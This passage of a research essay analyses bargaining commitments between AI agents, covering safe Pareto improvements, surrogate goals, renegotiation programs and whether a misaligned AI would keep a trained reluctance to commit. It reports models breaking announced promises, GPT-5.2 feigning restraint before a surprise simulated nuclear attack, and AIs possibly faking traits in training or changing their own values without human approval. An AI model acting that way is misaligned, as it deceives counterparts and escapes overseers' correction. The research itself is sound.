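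The protocol works only for commitments that agents make through the shared system. An AI that locks in a successor on its own computers avoids the delay. The other participants would have to penalise such commitments, and each would prefer to leave that to the others. An agent could also announce its decision publicly and pay a trusted intermediary to seal and submit it. The announcement would then be credible, but nobody else would have the information needed to cancel the commitment. Agents would probably accept the rules more readily before they knew which of them was fastest.

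### Passing a deadlock to another procedure

Clifton suggests that agents could arrange their commitments in layers. If their first commitments are incompatible, they move to a second bargaining procedure, and if that fails, to a third. The two successors might first demand 60 each, then each name a formula for a fair division, and finally toss a coin to choose between the formulas.

Both agents must already have adopted the same next step for a deadlock, or they will disagree about that too. How good the next step is also affects their opening demands. Suppose they are dividing 100 and any deadlock leads to an even split. A counterpart facing a demand for 60 can now get 50 by making an incompatible demand, so it will no longer accept 40. An agent can also open with a demand for 90 without risk, since it will get at least 50. The opening demands therefore no longer determine the split, and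 an agent that expected to get 60 under the old arrangement will not agree to the new one.

A fallback that gives each side 30 avoids this problem. Accepting 40 is still better than getting 30 in a deadlock, so a demand for 60 still works, but if demands collide, each side ends up 80 units better off than in a fight. This limits the damage from disagreement without deciding who should get what, whereas the escape clause and the Boomerang protocol change whose demand prevails.

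### Keeping the demands and softening the clash

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea with an example in which two countries want the same oil-rich desert. Each parliament leaves the decision to a representative whose judgement it trusts. Each representative can demand the desert or give it up, with or without an army. Having an army is always an advantage, so both will raise one, and if both demand the desert, they will fight a devastating war.

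The parliaments don't know what their representatives will decide, but they can still make a war impossible. Each tells its representative to leave the army at home and to consider a clash between two unarmed demands as bad as a war. The representatives then see the same choices and payoffs as before, so they should make the same decisions. But if both demand the desert, the clash is now harmless. Each instruction must depend on the other parliament giving the same one, since either country could otherwise send an army against an unarmed neighbour.

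The two AIs could similarly agree to replace a real war with a simulated one and honour its outcome. If each has an even chance of winning all 100 units, a collision is worth an average of 50 to each instead of −50. But the successors must still bargain as if failure would lead to a real fight. Otherwise neither would accept 40, and they would have the same problem as with an even split after every deadlock.

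Agents that know a clash will be harmless may also bind themselves more often. In the running example, an agent gains by binding itself to 60 only if fewer than 10% of counterparts are already bound. Eliminating the 50-unit loss from conflict raises that threshold to 20%. When 15% are bound, an agent that would have waited and averaged 48.5 can now bind itself and average 51. Its flexible counterparts then get 40 instead of 50, and its bound ones get nothing instead of 60. Counterparts that foresee this will refuse to take part.

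The Center on Long-Term Risk has identified two conditions that might reassure an agent's counterparts. Under participation independence, the agent makes the same demand whether or not its counterpart takes part. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the demand it would have made if it had known in advance that the counterpart would not take part. An agent that demands 60 from everyone meets the first condition, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50 without the prospect of a harmless clash. Researchers have not settled which condition counterparts would insist on.

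The original argument is also incomplete, because it shows only that the parliaments do better with the new instructions than by letting their representatives play the game as it stands. They might do as well or better with a third instruction, such as an order to demand the desert in all circumstances.

### Checking afterwards instead of reading minds

Each parliament must also be sure that the other's representative treats a harmless clash as a war, which is hard to verify without seeing how the representative makes decisions. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) therefore studies commitments that others can check by watching what happens. In a token game, the players write down their moves and reveal them at the same time. These moves have no effect in themselves, but the players have promised to carry out a particular action or lottery for each combination of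 moves.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken. The second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second nothing. The second driver would never do this in ordinary play, but the option creates value that the two can share.

| Moves | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the token game |
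|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First goes straight, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second goes straight | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

To produce the payoffs in the second row, the second driver concedes and the first pays the second 3 units. If both go straight in the token game, a lottery gives them a 5 in 12 chance of actually crashing, and otherwise they both swerve. Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the drivers have the same incentives as before. No outcome is worse for either driver, and most are better.

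This method cannot reduce the loss when both AIs demand 60, even if they can pay each other. When one demands 60 and the other accepts 40, they already divide the full amount, so neither can gain except at the other's expense. The token game must therefore leave an agent's payoffs of 60 and 40 unchanged. But if it rescales all the agent's payoffs in the same way, keeping those two fixed also fixes the rest, including the −50 from conflict.

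Sauerberg and Oesterheld get around this limit by letting the AIs trade with an outsider. For example, an outsider could pay each AI 10 units whenever their token demands do not collide. If the demands do collide, the AIs divide the resource peacefully but each pays the outsider 90, which leaves it with −40 instead of −50. The outsider breaks even if the chance of a collision is 10%, and profits if it is higher. Each AI is 10 units better off in every case, so its incentives to demand 60 or concede do not change. Both AIs must be able to pay 90 units, and neither can be allowed to back out after a collision.

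### Renegotiation programs

AIs that can read each other's code may not need an outsider. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, propose renegotiation programs, which add a fallback to whatever bargaining strategy an agent already had. In simplified form, such a program works as follows:

```
if the counterpart also uses a renegotiation program:
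    result = what our two original strategies would do
    if we both propose the same improvement on result:
        carry out the improvement
    else:
        carry out result
else:
    follow my original strategy
```

If both AIs' original strategies are to demand 60, they fight and each gets −50. If both also have renegotiation programs that propose leaving the resource unused instead, each gets 0. Against a counterpart without a renegotiation program, each AI still demands 60.

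The agent seems to lose nothing by using the program, as long as a counterpart that does not renegotiate treats it exactly as it would have treated the agent's original strategy. If the counterpart does not renegotiate, or proposes a different improvement, the outcome is the same as without the program. If the two proposals match, the outcome is at least as good for both. But an agent that expects counterparts to bargain harder against anyone with a fallback might prefer not to have one.

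The AIs may also propose different improvements. If A proposes to replace the fight with a 60–40 split and B proposes 40–60, they fight because the proposals don't match. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve it by letting each program announce a set of acceptable improvements, which can depend on how the other program chooses its own set. If the sets overlap, a rule agreed in advance selects one of the shared outcomes.

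They prove that, under certain assumptions, agents are willing to use programs that guarantee each of them at least its worst payoff from any efficient outcome. (An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse.) In the running example, every division of the 100 units is efficient, including those that leave an agent with nothing, so the guarantee is 0. This protects the AIs from the 50-unit loss, but the prize may still go to waste.

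The guarantee is worth more in another of their examples, in which two AI assistants are trying to arrange a meeting. Each principal has a favourite time, worth 3 to that principal and 1 to the other. A third time is worth 1 to both, and failing to meet is worth 0. If each assistant insists on its own principal's favourite, the principals do not meet. Since each principal gets at least 1 from either of the two efficient times (the favourites), the guarantee ensures that they meet.

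The guarantee stops at this level because a better fallback would encourage B to hold out for it. Suppose A adds to its set only outcomes that give B no more than B would get by conceding everything. B then has no reason to steer A towards them. If A also accepted an outcome that gave B 40, B might reject everything else to get it. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that agents with certain beliefs will not go beyond the guaranteed minimum.

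The proof assumes that the agents know each other's payoffs, can read each other's programs exactly, and submit them at the same time. It also assumes they are certain that counterparts will not respond to a more generous fallback by bargaining harder. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the published program undermines this last assumption because it offers the fallback even to counterparts that do bargain harder, so they have little to lose by doing so. The proposed fix is to withhold the fallback from such counterparts, but researchers have yet to confirm formally that this works. Counterparts might also look only at whether an agent uses safe Pareto improvements, and demand more from those that do. Unpublished work by the Center suggests that the main argument does not depend on simultaneous choices, although an agent that moves first may be able to influence what the others commit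 to.

### Surrogate goals

An agent can also limit the damage by changing what others threaten. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann proposed that the agent adopt an additional goal that is meaningless in itself, such as preventing the existence of a platinum sphere of a particular size. Others can then threaten this surrogate goal instead of what the agent originally cared about.

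*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) describes a more practical version. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob instructs his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, she still loses $100, but Bob's business is unharmed.

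In the running example, a counterpart that demands 60 could threaten the surrogate goal instead of 50 units that the agent's developer cares about. The agent concedes as often as before, so the developer loses the same share of the resource through concessions. But when the agent refuses, the developer's loss from the fight falls from 50 to 0. The counterpart only has to redirect its threats; it does not have to adopt anything similar itself, as it does with the parliaments' instructions.

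The counterpart has to believe that the agent cares equally about its original goal and the surrogate. Even then, it has no reason to switch to threatening the surrogate, because both threats are equally effective. The agent can give it a reason by yielding to a surrogate threat that is slightly easier to carry out as readily as it would to the original threat, but this also makes threats a little more profitable. Alternatively, the agent can give in less often to threats against its original goal, which may backfire if the counterpart ignores the surrogate. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that either side may also have private information about how attractive each target is. The agent may then misjudge how attractive the surrogate has to be.

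### When waiting closes an option

The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitment. This is because an agent that already has a surrogate goal has something to lose from a surrogate threat. In the running example, it counts a fight over the surrogate as a loss of 50, so it still binds itself to 60 only if fewer than 10% of counterparts are bound.

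If the agent sets its demand first and plans to adopt the surrogate goal later, it knows that a fight will destroy nothing it now cares about, so it can bind itself whenever fewer than 20% are bound. A counterpart that sees this has reason to ignore the surrogate and threaten the original goal, because the agent would not have risked this demand without the planned surrogate. Adopting the surrogate goal later does not remove that reason, because the demand is already fixed. The order matters more if counterparts insist on foreknowledge independence, which rules out demands that an agent makes only because it expects to be protected.

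An agent may need to commit early to limiting the damage from clashing demands so that it can safely wait before making its own. Waiting is valuable when new information could change the decision. Learning that a counterpart is committed to demanding 60 changes what the agent should demand, but the agent would prefer a clash to be less destructive whether the counterpart is committed to 60, committed to 90 or flexible. If a fallback limits the damage without changing bargaining power, the agent gains little by waiting to adopt it and may lose the opportunity.

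Early fallbacks also carry some risk. If two agents hurriedly commit to different fallbacks, both may fail to take effect, and an agent that misjudges how counterparts will respond may encourage them to demand more. The Center also does not know whether moving second makes safe Pareto improvements harder to arrange. If it does, an agent could lose the opportunity by letting its counterpart commit first. The Center warns that attempts to keep the option open could backfire by delaying commitments that would have made safe Pareto improvements easier.

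Developers could also remove this option accidentally. Suppose they forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, to guard against misalignment. If a war between AIs then wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal, and the AI could not adopt one. The Center suggests an exception that would let the AI change its values only to adopt a surrogate goal, and only if it cannot consult a human. The developers would have to write this exception before the conflict began.

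## Whether a self-interested AI would keep a disposition to hold back

Developers could also train an AI to be slow to bind itself to demands. This training might work even if other parts of alignment failed, leaving an AI that pursues its own goals but still hesitates to commit early. If the AI can modify itself, it may eventually evaluate whether hesitating serves those goals.

### Proposals to train caution

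Clifton suggests building AGIs that reason more cautiously about commitment and take steps to limit the harm from incompatible ones. Human overseers could have a manual describing which kinds of reasoning about commitment to encourage, which to discourage, and perhaps which to prevent altogether while AGI is new. The manual would only have to stop early AIs from locking in something catastrophic before they had thought the subject through, so it could be written without first solving the theory of bargaining.

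Clifton's manual is for AIs that are trying to do what their overseers want. In Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), Lukas Finnveden considers what developers could still achieve if they failed to build such AIs. They might influence which kind of misaligned AI they got, and some kinds would deal better with other powerful agents. He suggests looking for traits that training can easily affect, such as a lack of spite, diminishing returns to resources, or the decision theory an AI uses. A reluctance to commit early would serve the same purpose, though it is not on his list.

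The Center on Long-Term Risk warned in April 2026 that training an AI to hold back could also delay the commitments that make safe Pareto improvements possible. This is one reason the Center concentrates on narrow failures of reasoning rather than broad patterns in how models bargain. An AI that was reluctant to make any commitment might adopt a surrogate goal too late, or miss a risk-sharing deal that both sides would sign only while neither knew who would win. It would be better for the AI to be reluctant only to make binding demands.

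### The argument from reversibility

An AI with this narrower reluctance could argue for keeping it as follows:

1. It can drop the reluctance later, but it cannot withdraw a binding demand.
2. While it holds back, it will learn things that could change what it should demand.
3. Holding back costs it only the opportunities that it misses in the meantime.
4. Those opportunities are worth less than what it expects to learn.

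If all four statements are true, the AI should keep the reluctance for now and reconsider later. This holds even if the AI does not value caution for its own sake or care what happens to anyone else.

However, an AI that dropped the reluctance would not be bound to anything either, and could still wait whenever waiting looked better. The reluctance changes what the AI does only when it estimates that binding itself is better, so the argument also needs a reason for the AI to distrust that estimate.

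One reason to keep the disposition is that wrongly committing can do the AI much more harm than wrongly holding back. In the running example, where conflict causes a loss of 50 units, an AI loses at most 10 units by wrongly holding back but can lose 90 by wrongly committing itself.

Another reason is that an AI tends to bind itself in the disputes where it has underestimated the danger. Suppose *p*, the chance that the counterpart is already bound, is really 15% in every dispute, but the AI's estimate is equally likely to be 5% or 25%. Its estimates are right on average, but it binds itself whenever its estimate is 5%, and each time it does, it loses 5 units on average.

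An AI that understood its errors could correct for them without a reluctance to bind, but it cannot correct in the same way for kinds of counterpart it has never thought of. In the earlier example, it was enough for 5% of counterparts to follow an unfamiliar fairness rule and fight over a demand for 60. The reluctance is a crude allowance for such gaps. It is worth keeping if the AI's oversights usually make binding look safer than it is, but not if they usually make it look more dangerous.

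### Being able to drop it in time

Suppose the AI needs a month to inspect its counterpart. If the counterpart is free, the AI can then drop its reluctance and bind itself to 60. As before, 5% of counterparts are already bound, and free ones accept any binding demand for 60 that they see. The table compares inspecting first with binding immediately and with a reluctance the AI can never drop.

| Chance that a free counterpart binds itself to 60 during the month | Bind now | Hold back for a month | Hold back permanently |
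|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 54.5 | 59 | 49.5 |
| 10% | 54.5 | 57.1 | 48.6 |
| 25% | 54.5 | 54.3 | 47.1 |
| 50% | 54.5 | 49.5 | 44.8 |

Holding back for the month is better than binding now if the chance of losing the opportunity is below about 24%. Holding back permanently is worse in every row. The AI therefore has a selfish reason to keep its reluctance only if it can drop it soon enough to use what it has learned.

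A self-interested AI may not be able to drop a disposition to hold back. An AI that can modify itself today might lose that ability if its developers change their security rules. The disposition might also lead the AI to delay dropping it, for instance if the AI came to see any change to its own bargaining behaviour as a commitment that it should put off.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, citing work by Cooper and colleagues, says that attitudes to decision theory are not self-correcting. An AI that uses its current decision theory to judge whether to change it may approve of that theory, however badly others think it performs. The Center therefore asks how far the incentives of future AIs might depend on the attitudes of earlier AIs and of the people who built them. An AI whose reluctance or eagerness to commit comes from such an attitude may keep it long after it has stopped being useful.

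A disposition to hold back could also disappear without the AI deciding to remove it. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) examined language models for two warning signs that their alignment might not survive their own reflection, one of which was unstable preferences. Both signs were stronger in larger and more capable models. Developers may also have reasons to weaken the disposition. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) predicts incentives to build systems that can make credible commitments, because such commitments often help people cooperate. A company that wanted its AI to close deals might train away the disposition along with other sources of delay.

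### When counterparts know about the reluctance

The table assumes that the counterpart's plans do not depend on the AI's disposition. If free counterparts know that the AI will never drop its reluctance, and all respond by binding themselves to 60, the AI gets 14.5 units less than it would by binding now. If they bind themselves to 90, it gets 43 units less.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) shows how a reputation for restraint can attract aggression. In its crisis simulation, three language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced their intentions and then chose their actual moves simultaneously. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and then showed it. Its opponents came to believe its announcements and escalated, and GPT-5.2 lost all four of these games against other models. In games with a deadline,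 it became far more aggressive and won six of eight.

The deadlines were part of the scenarios, so other differences between the scenarios may explain some of this change. Each game also ended with a winner and a loser, whereas an agent that holds back in bargaining can still get 40 or 50 units. But counterparts in the simulation did learn about a model's restraint from its behaviour, without inspecting its code.

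An AI could try to drop its reluctance secretly. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 repeatedly acted less aggressively than it had threatened to, then launched a large nuclear attack on its opponent, which had expected it to hold back. A simulated accident turned the attack into all-out nuclear war. Surprise helps an attacker, but a bargainer gains from a binding demand only if the counterpart sees it in time. If the counterpart has already bound itself because it believes the AI is reluctant, secretly dropping that reluctance leads to conflict.

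The AI could instead keep a reluctance that others find hard to exploit. For example, it could hesitate to demand more than half but commit to an even split as soon as a counterpart seemed likely to move first. This would limit its losses from greedy counterparts, though it would still collide with any that had already demanded 60. Apart from the argument about reversibility, an AI loses bargaining power if others know that it never carries out threats, but it may have a reason to hold back if it expects similar agents to make the same choice.

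### When the AI is confident about its counterpart

If the AI has good evidence that its counterpart is free and will give way, it has little to learn by waiting. Suppose it puts the chance that the counterpart is bound at 1%, which makes binding better than holding back by 9 units on average. It also suspects that it may have misunderstood the situation so badly that the true chance is 50%, which would make binding worse by 40 units. Holding back is then better only if the chance of such a misunderstanding exceeds about 18%. If conflict destroys 150 units instead of 50, that threshold falls to about 8%.

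A capable AI might reasonably think its chance of being so wrong was lower than that, and drop the reluctance. The argument from reversibility therefore doesn't give it a reason to hold back in every dispute. How much it should doubt its predictions depends on its record, and a good average record may not be enough to justify confidence. The models in Payne's simulation usually predicted their opponents well, but made some of their worst errors when a deadline changed how an opponent behaved. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's failure to follow through on a nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then escalated and won. An AI that has seen a counterpart only in minor disputes may be similarly overconfident about an important one.

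### How risk aversion strengthens the argument

So far the AI has cared only about the average number of units it gets. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to be risk-averse about resources, so that they would, for example, choose a guaranteed $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. The proposal is mainly meant to make misaligned AIs prefer a modest, reliable payment to a risky rebellion. A binding demand is also a gamble, so the same preference would make an AI more reluctant to make one.

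Forethought recommends a utility function of the form

*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−*αw*),

where *w* is the AI's wealth and a larger *α* means more aversion to risk. The table applies it to the running example, with wealth measured in the units under dispute. At *α* = 0.01, the AI values an even chance of 0 or 100 units the same as a certain 38. At *α* = 0.03, it values the same gamble at about 21.

| Attitude to risk | Bind if *p* is below, when conflict destroys 50 | Bind if *p* is below, when conflict destroys 150 |
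|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 10% | 5% |
| *α* = 0.01 | 5.6% | 1.5% |
| *α* = 0.03 | 1.4% | 0.06% |

Even moderate risk aversion nearly halves the first threshold. When conflict is very destructive, a strongly risk-averse AI will bind itself only if it is almost certain that its counterpart is free.

Risk aversion may also last longer than a bare reluctance. A reluctant AI sometimes holds back even when it thinks binding itself would serve its goals better, so it can see the reluctance as an obstacle. A risk-averse AI holds back because that is the better choice given what it wants. Forethought argues that an AI would have no obvious reason to abandon this kind of risk aversion on reflection. This risk aversion satisfies the standard axioms of expected utility, so nobody can exploit the AI by offering it a series of trades that each look attractive but together leave it worse off.

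Many risk-averse agents would become bolder if they faced the same gamble often enough. Suppose an AI has a thousand copies in separate disputes, each with a 7% chance of meeting a bound counterpart. Binding gains the AI an average of 3 units per dispute, and across a thousand independent disputes the total is almost certain to be positive. But an AI with Forethought's utility function and an *α* of 0.01 would refuse to bind in a single such dispute, and would therefore refuse to bind in all thousand together.

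But waiting can be the riskier choice. Suppose a counterpart offers to sign an even split today. If the AI waits, it has an 85% chance of getting 60 units and a 15% chance of getting only 10 because the counterpart binds itself first. Waiting averages 52.5 units, so a risk-neutral AI would refuse the offer. At *α* = 0.03, the AI values the gamble at about 46 units, so it signs. Risk aversion discourages demands that might collide but encourages early agreements, which is closer to what the Center on Long-Term Risk wants than a general reluctance to commit. But if others know that an AI is risk-averse, they can expect it to stay out of a race and concede to whoever moves first.

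### What current models do

Language models often hold back in games like Chicken. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on realistic scenarios structured like various games, including 379 based on Chicken. Each model played against itself. In the Chicken scenarios, both sides cooperated an average of 77% of the time, ranging from 92% for Claude 4.5 Opus to 36% for a small Qwen model.

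This cooperation is weak evidence about a self-interested AI. The researchers examined the reasoning of four models. Across all the games, these models mentioned fairness and total welfare more often when the outcome was good for both sides, and maximising their own payoff more often when it was not. Adding explicit payoffs to the scenarios also made several models more selfish. A model that swerves because it cares about the other driver might stop swerving if it stopped caring, even if it saw value in keeping its options open.

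Cobben and colleagues also tested ways to improve the outcomes in six models. Most helped, but two made outcomes worse in Chicken. When prompts described a binding contract under which the other party would swerve, models often went straight, and crashes rose from 6% to 38%. With a non-binding promise to swerve, crashes rose to 26%. The models readily took advantage of a counterpart they expected to yield, and an AI known to hold back risks being treated the same way.

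Models also differ in how they treat announcements. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had three models form a private plan, announce a move and then act, over ten rounds of six games. Some models treated announcements as binding and others as cheap talk, which made their payoffs differ in every round. Models that broke their word had usually planned to. The same model could be completely honest in one game and deviate almost every time in another. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) assigned promises to models in one-shot games and found that the models readily broke them out of self-interest. An AI that waits to hear what its counterpart has committed to could therefore give way to a demand that was never binding.

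None of these experiments tests the timing of commitment. The contracts in *GT-HarmBench* are part of the prompt, the announcements in the other studies bind nobody, and Payne's players move simultaneously. Some theoretical work gets closer. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes games in which players can decline to commit in advance, but players can commit only in a single phase before they act, so a player that declines cannot bind itself later. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to let a language model either bind itself now or wait, learn what its counterpart has done, and then decide. Nobody yet knows whether models would bind themselves less often as conflict became more destructive, or more often as their commitments became easier to see.

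Models may also be bad at telling useful commitments from dangerous ones. The Center on Long-Term Risk has found that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with substantial background material, though they help with some conceptual tasks. It describes this evidence as anecdotal and plans more systematic tests. If the finding holds, a model trained to be careful about commitments might delay adopting a surrogate goal for the same reasons it would delay committing to a demand for 60.

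### How far a trained disposition reaches

Developers can already give a model a narrow bargaining disposition. Oesterheld and colleagues tried four ways of making language models respond to a threat to burn money as they would to an ordinary threat, and tested them on 101 scenarios. Fine-tuning the model and using a three-step procedure both worked much better than just instructing it. In the three-step procedure, the model first decides whether a scenario contains a threat to burn money. If so, it rewrites the scenario with an ordinary threat instead, then responds to the new version in a separate conversation that need not mention surrogate goals. This procedure had the fewest side effects on other behaviour.

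The separate conversation keeps the model from finding reasons to abandon the disposition. If the model knew that the threat was only to burn money, it might notice that no real harm would follow and refuse to give in. An AI that examines its own reluctance to commit has this kind of knowledge. Outside software can hide the reason for a disposition from a model in a test, but perhaps not from an AI that can inspect and modify the software.

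Fine-tuning changes the model itself, but Finnveden doubts that the change would carry over to situations where humans no longer had full control. Gradient descent, which adjusts a model during training, might produce a shallow fix that worked only in cases like those the developers could test. He thinks a trait is somewhat more likely to carry over if it appears after broad changes, such as different pre-training data, without much targeted correction. He also suggests testing whether models would try to preserve surrogate goals while modifying themselves or designing their successors, and the same test would suit a reluctance to commit.

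The content of the training may matter too. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues found that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas almost eliminated the models' own misbehaviour in a test with fictional dilemmas. Training on cases like those in the test improved test scores but not the results of separate audits. The study did not concern bargaining, but teaching an AI why early demands are dangerous may likewise work better than rewarding it for swerving in thousands of games of Chicken.

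There is some direct evidence about risk aversion. Forethought reports early experiments in which models that learned to be risk-averse about small gambles were substantially, though imperfectly, risk-averse about astronomically large ones. Forethought also expects a model to learn risk aversion quickly, perhaps before it understands its situation well enough to fake the trait during training. However, the large gambles were hypothetical, and developers cannot safely test whether an AI holds back by giving it a real chance to take over the world.
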